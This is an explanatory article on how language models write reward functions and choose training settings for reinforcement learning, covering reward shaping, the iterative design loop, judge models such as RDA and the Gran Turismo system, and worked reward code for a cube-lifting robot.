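# Using language models to design rewards and tune hyperparameters for reinforcement learning

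## Why rewards and training settings are found by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by acting. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward and choose the settings of the learning algorithm, such as the size of its updates. No formula can derive either one from a description of the task, so people usually guess, train, look at the result and guess again. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of this work. They write the reward code or pick the settings, read the results of a training run, and revise their choices.

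A small task will serve to introduce the vocabulary. It comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study that compares reward-design methods on a common benchmark called BIRD. A robot arm must pick up a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The policy is the trained controller, usually a neural network, which maps what the robot observes (joint angles, the position of the cube) to what it does next (motor commands). The reward might be a sum of three reward components, one for reaching the cube, one for lifting it and one for holding it up. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

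G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return. At γ = 0.9 it adds less than 0.0001, so an arm that needs a hundred steps to reach the cube would gain almost no return from reaching it. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

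Two training algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), runs the current policy for a while, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It clips each update so that moving an action's probability beyond a set range gains nothing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for language models. GRPO drops the second network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward, and instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer with the rest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines this comparison as the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer scores about +1.7 and the wrong ones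 about −0.6 each. A further penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient, keeps the policy close to a reference model.

### The reward design problem

The person who sets up the cube task cares about how often the arm completes the hold. Eight successes in ten attempts give a task score of 0.8. The reward is a means to that end, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the two things separate places in a formal definition. In the notation now common, the designer looks for

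R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))], taken over all candidate rewards R.

Here A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward and returns a policy. F is the task score of that policy (many papers call it fitness), and E is an average over the randomness of training and evaluation. The formula does not require R to resemble F. Running A takes the most compute, and in general the only way to find out how well a reward works is to train a policy on it.

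People often avoid training on the task score itself because it is sparse. An untrained robot arm moves more or less at random and will almost never lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, so nearly every attempt scores zero, and the zeros don't show which attempts came closer. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes a mild case. An agent that saw only nearby squares had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single opening in a strip of lava. With a reward only for reaching the goal, ten PPO runs of three million steps each ended at an average success rate of 76%, and one run never learned. Deaths in the lava were frequent only early on. Later failures were mostly timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent had not crossed the strip. Adding a signal for progress along the shortest open path raised average success to 93%, and every run learned.

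The best training reward can also differ from the task score by including things that the score ignores. Singh, Lewis and Barto put a simulated agent in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning values to the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Many of these beat the best reward built from fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and positive values when it was fed. The difference of 0.04 is a penalty for thirst, and every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty. The useful range was narrow, however, and some rewards that kept the agent from thirst far more of the time still produced low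 fitness. A learner with unlimited time could discover for itself that drinking leads to eating, but this agent had a lifetime of only 75,000 steps, so the thirst penalty helped considerably.

### Shaping, and how a bonus goes wrong

Adding hints of this kind is called reward shaping. In a classic example of shaping going wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

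*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the case to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight to the goal therefore earns 97 in total. If each of the three earlier moves toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Rolling forward and back then gains the rider 1 each time, and the rider can repeat this indefinitely.

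| Route (no discounting) | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops forward and back, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| A hundred loops, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The last column uses the remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s' is then

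bonus = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, γ = 1 and the potentials along the row are −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal. A move forward still earns 3 extra, but a move back now loses 3, so the bonuses in a loop cancel and the penalty for its two moves remains. Every entry in the last column is 9 more than the entry without a bonus.

The gap is constant because the potentials between the first and last states cancel when the discounted bonuses are added up over an episode. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an episode of T steps, this leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.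 Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

In its classical form, the guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed throughout training, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out. It also covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. In the lava grid, a potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain in learning speed over the bare goal reward, and in the first 500,000 steps it raised the share of episodes that ended in lava from about 23% to 53%. This happened because the potentials in that experiment were negative, and falling into lava ends the episode and resets the potential to zero, which gives the agent a bonus. Halfway to the goal, that bonus is about +0.5,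 compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or falls into lava, but early in training the policy responds to the immediate reward.

The damage was far worse without the potential-based form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a plain progress bonus, which rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away. They calculated that an agent could get a discounted return of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

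Most rewards that work in practice lack the guarantee that comes with potential-based rewards. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses. Language models often write rewards of this kind too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards are not potential-based and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour long episodes over finished ones. Designers cannot rely on theory to guarantee the result of such rewards, so they have to train a policy and look at what it does.

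### Hyperparameters

Training settings are also found by trial and error. These settings, called hyperparameters, are values that someone fixes from outside the learning algorithm. The main ones are the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy), the discount factor, the clip range in PPO, the amount of experience gathered before each update, the batch size, and the entropy coefficient, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions so that it keeps exploring. Training a language model with GRPO adds the KL coefficient and the group size. The lava-grid experiments used a learning rate of 0.00025, a discount factor of 0.99, a clip range of 0.2, an entropy coefficient of zero and ten passes over each batch of experience, all taken from a public collection of settings that others had already tuned.

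Newer algorithms tend to have more hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 in DQN, an algorithm from 2015, and 25 in its successor Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. Trying five values for each of the 16 would give about 150 billion combinations. In the paper's more than 4.3 million runs of PPO variants on simulated bodies, some settings scored near the top on Halfcheetah, a running robot, but poorly on Swimmer. The paper measures sensitivity as the average score with settings tuned separately for each environment, minus the average score with the best single combination of settings for all of them. PPO variants that raised the tuned score also raised the sensitivity, which suggests that part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from heavier tuning.

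It is hard to predict which settings matter. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm it tested on 54 Atari games. The pattern was much less regular across 57 continuous-control tasks, where someone who tuned only the learning rate and a few other standard settings could miss the main source of variation.

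One reason for this fragility is that the learner produces its own data. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) identify this as a difficulty particular to reinforcement learning in their survey, *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*. In ordinary machine learning, a badly chosen learning rate spoils the fit to a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a bad update makes a worse policy, which then gathers worse experience for the next update to learn from. The discount factor is part of the formal problem, but practitioners often treat it as another setting, training with a value that makes learning tractable and then reporting undiscounted rewards.

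Rewards and training settings also interact. Doubling a reward changes the scale of the numbers that the algorithm learns from, which changes the learning rate or entropy coefficient that works best. Singh and colleagues allowed for this in 2009 by testing each reward under a coarse grid of learning and exploration rates and keeping its best result. This treats every candidate reward fairly but multiplies the number of training runs.

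### The shared loop

Researchers who design rewards and tune training settings by hand repeat a cycle of trial and error, sometimes jokingly called "graduate student descent". This is still the normal practice. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error. Automated methods follow the same cycle but use programs to carry out its steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the common pattern, which runs as follows.

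1. Propose. A designer model reads a description of the task, often together with the source code of the environment, and writes one or more candidate rewards. It normally does not see the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with the benchmark.
2. Check. A program discards candidates that crash, and some methods also try to estimate a candidate's quality before spending any training on it.
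3. Train. Each surviving candidate gets a policy-training run of its own, or several.
4. Score. The method measures how well each trained policy did.
5. Select. It keeps the best candidate, or a small population of good ones.
6. Revise. The designer model receives the results and writes new candidates, and the loop starts again.

Almost all of the computation is in the third step, training. Five rounds of ten candidates, at a million environment steps per candidate, take 50 million steps. Training can rarely be skipped, because candidates that look equally sensible can perform very differently. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight generated rewards all passed the check, but the policies trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. A hyperparameter search works the same way, except that each candidate is a list of settings instead of reward code. *Automated Reinforcement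 Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) depicts this search as an outer loop that feeds evaluation results back into the choice of algorithm and settings.

The methods differ in the fourth step. Some rank candidates by the task score, which is the success rate or whatever else F measures, and pass that number back to the designer model. Instead of using the task score, others have a judge model, typically one that can interpret images, look at frames of the policy's behaviour and rate how far it completed the task. The BIRD study calls the first kind supervised and the second unsupervised. A supervised search requires someone to define success as a computable number beforehand. An unsupervised search can start from a sentence of instructions, but it optimizes for whatever the judge rates highly, including behaviour the judge rates highly by mistake.

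Automated search of this kind is older than language models. The 2009 study tried every reward on its list. In 2010 Niekum, Barto and Spector searched for rewards by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps those that score well, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh improved rewards by gradient ascent while the agent was running. Automating any part of the set-up became known as automated reinforcement learning, or AutoRL. Parker-Holder and colleagues trace its methods back to the 1980s. They credit Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one, with a significant improvement to the Go program AlphaGo. In 2019 Faust, Francis and Mehta applied large-scale tuning to reward components that people had already defined. Searching freely over programs took a great many training runs, and the methods that used less computation needed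 a fixed family of rewards or access to the agent's inner workings. From 2023, language models that could write code made it possible to search over programs using a task description and knowledge of programming, where earlier searches had mutated programs blindly. BIRD now implements fourteen published methods, from a simplified version of the 2009 search to those of 2026, as configurations of the same loop.

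## Deciding how a trained policy will be scored

The designer has to choose the task score, F, before anyone writes a reward, because every later step uses it to tell good candidates from bad ones. The designer can write a program that computes the score, or have a judge model or people rate recordings of the policy.

A program can read the simulator's state exactly. In PlugCharger, a simulated task in which a robot arm plugs in a charger, an attempt succeeds if the charger ends up within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the right pose. Errors that small are hard to see on video, and the check takes almost no compute. But a program checks only what its author thought to include. If it checks only whether a package has reached its destination, a humanoid robot that throws the package there gets a full score. For some goals, such as winning a car race with good sportsmanship,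 nobody has a good formula.

A judge model needs only a task description and some images. It may detect the throw even without a rule against throwing, but it can't detect forces and sometimes misinterprets the images. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) puts the computing cost of an open judge model for robot videos at about $0.19 per thousand judgments, excluding video processing.

People are the best judges of whether a policy does what they wanted, but they are slow. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each search that used a judge model evaluated three recorded attempts by each of 40 policies, or 120 recordings. The study's two human raters produced 300 usable ratings in all, enough for two and a half searches. Some methods still use people for part of the work. Eureka can take a person's written comments between rounds, and REvolve, another search method, can rank candidates by which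 videos people prefer.

### RDA: rating each part of the task

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the programmed score with a judge model and uses the judge's remarks to revise the reward. In this system, RDA, GPT-5 both designs the reward and acts as the judge. In one task, a humanoid robot must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while keeping contact with it.

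The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. The package task has seven, including getting behind the box, placing both hands on its rear face, and stopping it within 0.1 metres of the destination. The model then writes several candidate rewards, four per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid ones. Each candidate is a weighted sum of components that follow the subtasks, and each component is scaled to between 0 and 1 before weighting. Training under each candidate may start from the best checkpoint of the previous round.

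RDA then records three attempts by each policy. For each attempt, the judge receives 20 images, the reward code, and the value of every reward component at the steps in those images. It gives each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes down its reasons. If a subtask fails, the judge assumes the later ones failed too, unless the images or numbers clearly show otherwise. The policy's score is the average over all attempts and subtasks. In one attempt at the package task, the robot crouched and pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. The judge gave full marks for getting behind the box and lining it up with the destination, and 0.5 for each of the other five subtasks, so the attempt scored 4.5/7, or about 0.64.

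RDA keeps the reward with the highest average and revises the subtask list before it revises the code. It may reword one subtask per round, and the number of subtasks stays the same. Here it changed the subtask about hands to require continuous contact with both palms. The designer model then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by a new term, the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. A robot that pushed with its torso alone would now earn very little for moving the box. The cycle runs for five rounds. One search takes roughly 20 to 40 A100 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

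Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, giving both the same model and training budget. Eureka saw success rates and statistics on the reward components but no images. On 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, RDA's policies succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka's 87%, compared with 74% for the reference rewards. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka's. The two methods differed more in how closely their policies followed the instruction, which the researchers rated from 0 to 1. RDA reached 0.70 on the humanoid tasks and Eureka 0.47. In an early round of the package task, RDA's policy delivered the package every time, but its rating was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, got 0.28.

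Most of the gain came from watching the recordings. On two tasks, PlugCharger and the package, adding this step to a version of Eureka that reused checkpoints raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting each task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment. These figures are averages over three seeds per task.

A second model, GPT-4.1, rated each policy's alignment from five videos. The researchers chose it over GPT-5 so that the system would not be grading itself, but they did not check its ratings against people's. The result shows that one model's judgments carry over to another, but both may miss the same faults. RDA also isn't entirely independent of the programmed score. It never ranks candidates by the benchmark's success rate, but the designer model sees the success condition in the environment's code and is instructed to give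 a large bonus for meeting it.

### Gran Turismo: choosing between pairs

A judge that gives marks has to use its scale consistently from one policy to the next. Saying which of two policies is better is often easier. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to train drivers for a racing game. They gave the designer model the deliberately vague goal of winning races while obeying motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship.

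In each round, the designer model writes ten candidate rewards, a filter keeps five, and the system trains a driver with each. It then compares all ten pairs of drivers. For each pair, it takes the first lap or the first three minutes of video, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips. A vision model receives matching clips from both drivers, together with the game's own data for every frame, and describes how the two differ. A language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better driver, with no ties allowed.

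The system turns these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each driver i gets a score bᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers driver i to driver j is

P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ))).

Suppose one driver has a score of 1.5 and another 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first driver about three times out of four. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judge's actual choices most probable. If the judge picked the second driver here, fitting would move the two scores closer together. With five drivers and one verdict per pair, the scores rank the drivers in the same order as counting wins. The model is more useful when the judge sees some pairs more often than others, or never sees some pairs at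 all.

The top driver's reward goes into the next round, along with written comments from a person who has watched that driver. After four rounds, a final driver trains on the winning reward for five times as long. The researchers ran ten such searches and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver with a reward that experts had refined by hand. They had no direct measure of sportsmanship, so they counted a driver as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy policies. All ten drivers were valid, and three had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

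When a language model wrote the comments instead of the person, only three of the ten drivers were valid, and one of those beat GT Sophy. Both versions used the same pairwise judge. A comparison always produces a winner, even in a round where all five drivers cut corners, and without the person's comments the designer model got no reliable signal that the winner was still breaking the rules.

To test the judge, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to watch videos of pairs of drivers and choose between the two drivers in each pair. Two people agreed 78.5% of the time. The judge agreed with people 74.1% of the time when it had both video and game data, 71.5% with the data alone and 63.0% with the video alone, where guessing would give 50%. The judge therefore came close to human agreement mainly by using the game data, and it was much worse than people at judging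 from video.

The same system also trained driving policies to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible. The game previously had no reward for either behaviour, and one search was enough to produce each, according to people who watched the results.

### How often judge models are right

Racing data is unusually rich, whereas most judges of robot behaviour work from images alone. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judge models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, but were close to guessing when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60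 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, judges tended to call the attempt a success, and more reasoning effort didn't fix this.

Newer models do much better on some robots. Chen found that GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on 268 attempts by a low-cost robot arm, using four frames per attempt. *FailBench* used a different sample from the same collection, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on it. RoboJev, which Chen trained partly on recordings of this arm, scored 95.2%, but only 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that its robot training had not covered. The model it started from scored slightly higher on those attempts, at 79.4%. A judge's accuracy on one robot is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

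The direction of the errors varies too. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, checked GPT-5 against human labels on 100 real clips. GPT-5 wrongly accepted only 5 of the 50 failures but missed 17 of the 50 successes, the opposite of the bias in *FailBench*. In *RoboWorld* (2026), which also works with generated videos, GPT-4o sometimes gave high marks to recordings in which the scene had hardly changed. Anyone who plans to use a judge should first test it, with the exact prompt, on a few dozen human-labelled clips.

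A loop like RDA also depends on the judge's explanations, which are less reliable than its verdicts. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) had judges classify why an attempt had succeeded or failed. The best result for any one policy was 63%, and no judge averaged more than 52% across three policies. When the gripper had touched nothing, judges often reported that it had made contact and tried to grasp something. Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. A designer model that relied on such a report would try to improve the grasp when the robot's problem was reaching the object.

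### What people saw in high-scoring policies

The BIRD study compared benchmark scores with human ratings. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies from the methods under comparison, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated the clips on five-point scales for completion (how fully the policy achieved the task) and naturalness (how closely it did so in the way the rater expected). The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score. A correlation of 1 means that the two put the clips in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

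| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm at a table) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

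The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for different reasons. The Assistax score depends on contact force. From the camera's distance, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient, and they gave credit for a plausible pose. On those tasks, the program had better information than the raters. The HumanoidBench score came from the reference reward, which is given for moving forward in roughly the right posture. The raters saw robots flailing their limbs and didn't count that as walking or crawling, a failure that the score didn't reflect.

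Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether the reward itself was the problem. One hopped backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the reference reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

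Such cases were a minority in the sample, where 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings. But a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates will tend to select them wherever the score rewards them, and the study's judge model, Claude Opus 5, offered limited protection. A search that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate ratings once the policies are already good. On low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human ratings.

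Ratings from two people can support only some of these conclusions. Both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. On the 24 clips that both rated for completion, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83, though they gave the same mark only 42% of the time. For naturalness, the correlation was 0.54 on 17 clips. This is enough agreement to conclude that completion ratings follow the benchmark score on Meta-World, but not to rank methods by naturalness or to tell whether completion ratings follow the score less closely on HumanoidBench than on Assistax, where the interval reaches down to zero. HumanoidBench also contributed only two tasks, but its naturalness ratings were nearly unanimous, with 70 of 73 at the bottom of the scale.

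The finding that these reference rewards are open to specification gaming depends much less on raters. A single robot that hops backwards and still earns a high reward for walking is enough to show it, and the 3 kN figure is a measured force.

### What a judge model needs to see

Some of the judges' errors come from missing evidence, which the designer can supply. In the BIRD study, the judge model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only when people looked at the clips, and they then rendered them again. A simple precaution is to have a person try to judge a few attempts from exactly the images the model will get. When a person labelled 200 robot videos from public collections for Chen, 65 were too ambiguous to judge.

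The images should cover the whole attempt. When RoboJev was given only the final frame, its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure on unfamiliar robots fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Close-ups also help. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome and cropped the video to it, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 2.3 points on average and by almost 11 on one simulated set. Even with cropping, its accuracy on contact-rich assembly reached only 0.59.

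Where success depends on something that images don't show, the judge needs a measurement of it, such as forward velocity for a walking task or contact force for scratching an arm. ERA-U, a modified version of RDA from the BIRD study, gives the judge the simulator's states along with the frames. It outperformed RDA, but it included four other changes, so the states may account for only part of the improvement. There is even less evidence from real robots. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include recordings of force or sound, but the benchmark tested judges on images and instructions only.

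These measurements should come from the simulator or the robot's sensors, not from the candidate reward. In RDA's package example, the judge cited a "hand contact" value of 0.14 as evidence that the robot was barely touching the box. But the reward code calculates that value from the position of the hands relative to the box, not from contact force. A hand hovering just behind the box would score almost as well as one pressing on it, so a judge relying on this value could confuse the two.

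## Writing the first reward and checking it before training

Once people have chosen a task score, the designer model can write its first candidate reward. The prompt describes the task and lists what a reward function can read from the simulator, such as the positions of the gripper and the cube. It also specifies the form of the answer. Methods differ in how much freedom that form gives the model and how much work people have to do beforehand.

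### Three ways to ask for a reward

The tightest form offers the model a fixed set of reward terms and lets it choose only the numbers. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used it for a simulated four-legged robot and for a robot arm with a dexterous hand. Each term measures how far some quantity is from a target, and the reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ),

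where rᵢ is the gap between the quantity and its target, n turns the gap into a penalty (here its square), and wᵢ is the weight. To make the four-legged robot stand on its hind legs, the model might set the target for torso height to 0.65 metres. On all fours, the torso is at 0.3 metres. With a weight of 1, the height term then contributes −(0.3 − 0.65)², or about −0.12, and it rises to 0 as the robot straightens up.

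To do this, GPT-4 first filled in a template describing the motion, then turned the description into function calls that set the targets. Without the template, it often left out that a hand has to get close to a drawer handle before it can open the drawer. The full system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movements. However, Yu and colleagues used a planner that searches for good actions in real time instead of training policies, so their result is only weak evidence that such rewards can teach a policy. The model also can't express anything the terms leave out, such as a reward that changes over time, and people must write a new template for each type of robot.

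*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) has the model write the whole reward function. Someone who knows the simulator first summarises it as a short set of Python classes. The summary shows, for instance, that a cube has a position and a velocity, and that the function `check_grasp` reports whether the gripper is holding an object. The prompt also lists what a manipulation reward usually contains and may include a worked example from a similar task.

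On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards did about as well as policies trained with the reference rewards, or better. The set-up favoured the reference rewards, because Xie and colleagues tuned the training hyperparameters for them and reused those settings for the generated rewards. The method also produced six new movements for two simulated bodies, including a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100%, which the researchers judged from video.

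Free-form code helped most with complicated shapes. When Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from Language to Rewards, it worked on only two of their ManiSkill2 tasks, because its reward terms treat an object as a single point, which describes a swivel chair poorly. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead supplied terms taken from the expert rewards, and the same approach then performed much like those rewards. How well the approach works depends heavily on who writes the terms.

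Text2Reward's summary takes expert work for every new simulator. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues avoid this by putting the environment's source code in the prompt, after a script cuts it down to the parts that define the state and action variables. This takes almost no preparation, but the code must be available and readable. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out that the code's owner may keep it private, and that a robot learning in the real world has no such code. Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a plain-language description instead. They report that its policies are comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that the average candidate reward function fails, so the method needs several runs to find a good one.

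### The parts of a reward function

The function below is a made-up example for lifting a cube by 0.2 metres. The variable names follow Text2Reward's summary.

```python
def compute_reward(self, action):
    gripper = self.robot.ee_pose.p
    cube = self.cubeA.pose.p
    distance = np.linalg.norm(gripper - cube)
    height = cube[2] - self.cube_half_size
    held = float(self.robot.check_grasp(self.cubeA))

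    temperature = 0.1
    parts = {
        "reach":   1.0 * np.exp(-distance / temperature),
        "grasp":   0.5 * held,
        "lift":    2.0 * held * np.clip(height / 0.2, 0, 1),
        "effort": -0.01 * np.sum(action ** 2),
    }
    return sum(parts.values()), parts
```

The first five lines of the body read the state. They give the positions of the gripper and the cube, the distance between them, the cube's height above the table, and whether the gripper is holding the cube (1 or 0).

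The `reach` component turns the distance into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means zero distance. The `grasp` component adds 0.5 at every step while the robot holds the cube. The `lift` component grows with height up to 0.2 metres. Because the code multiplies it by `held`, a robot that knocks the cube into the air gets no `lift` reward. The `effort` component penalises large motor commands. This arm takes seven commands, each between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.07 per step.

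The numbers in front are the weights. A robot that holds the cube on the table earns about 1.5 per step before the effort penalty, and one that holds it at the target height earns about 3.5, so lifting is worthwhile. In one of Text2Reward's generated rewards for this task, holding the cube earned 0.2 per step and lifting it to the target added only about 0.07. With an example reward in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a better-balanced version, in which holding the cube earned 1 and lifting it added up to 0.76. Success replaced all the other components, which could total at most 3, with a reward of 5.

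The last line returns the total reward, which the learning algorithm uses, and its separate components. Eureka and CARD (Sun et al.) both require this format because it lets a program record how each component changes during training.

The temperature sets the distance at which `reach` gives useful guidance. The table shows how much the component rises when the gripper moves one centimetre closer to the cube. The last row shows a similar transform from several of the rewards Xie and colleagues printed, both generated and expert-written.

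| Transform of distance d (metres) | Value at 30 cm | Gain at 30 cm | Gain at 10 cm | Gain at 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−d / 0.02) | 0.0000003 | 0.0000002 | 0.004 | 0.239 |
| exp(−d / 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| exp(−d / 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 1 − tanh(5d) | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

At a temperature of 0.02, a gripper that starts 30 centimetres away gets practically no signal. At 0.5, it gets some guidance at every distance, but it earns more than half of the maximum reward without moving, and the last few centimetres add little. For a given distance d, the slope is exp(−d/T)/T, which is largest when the temperature T equals d. A sensible starting value for T is therefore the distance at which guidance matters most.

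### Does the code run, and do the components balance?

Running the function on a few states is the check that takes the least compute. Sun and colleagues found that 6% of the rewards written with Language to Rewards caused errors, compared with 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD. The model often used variables that didn't exist or ignored the required format. These figures don't show whether source code or a Python summary works better, because Sun and colleagues gave Eureka the same summary as Text2Reward. Xie and colleagues, who used an earlier version of GPT-4, reported an error rate of 10%, which fell almost to zero when they sent the error messages back to the model. CARD discards faulty code and asks the model for a new version, up to ten times, because a model that repairs an error may also change the logic of the reward.

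Code that runs can still have badly balanced components. In the example above, a gripper 30 centimetres from the cube gains 0.005 in reward by moving a centimetre closer, but the penalty for a step at full effort is 0.07. Being closer also increases the reward at every later step, but a policy early in training may learn to keep still. With a temperature of 0.5 and an effort weight of 0.001, the same step gains 0.011 and the penalty is at most 0.007.

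In CARD, Sun and colleagues prompt the designer model to rescale any reward component that is much larger than the others, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any that hardly changes. They give the model this advice along with training results, but people can check the size and variation of each component on a few recorded attempts before any training.

### Ranking stored attempts

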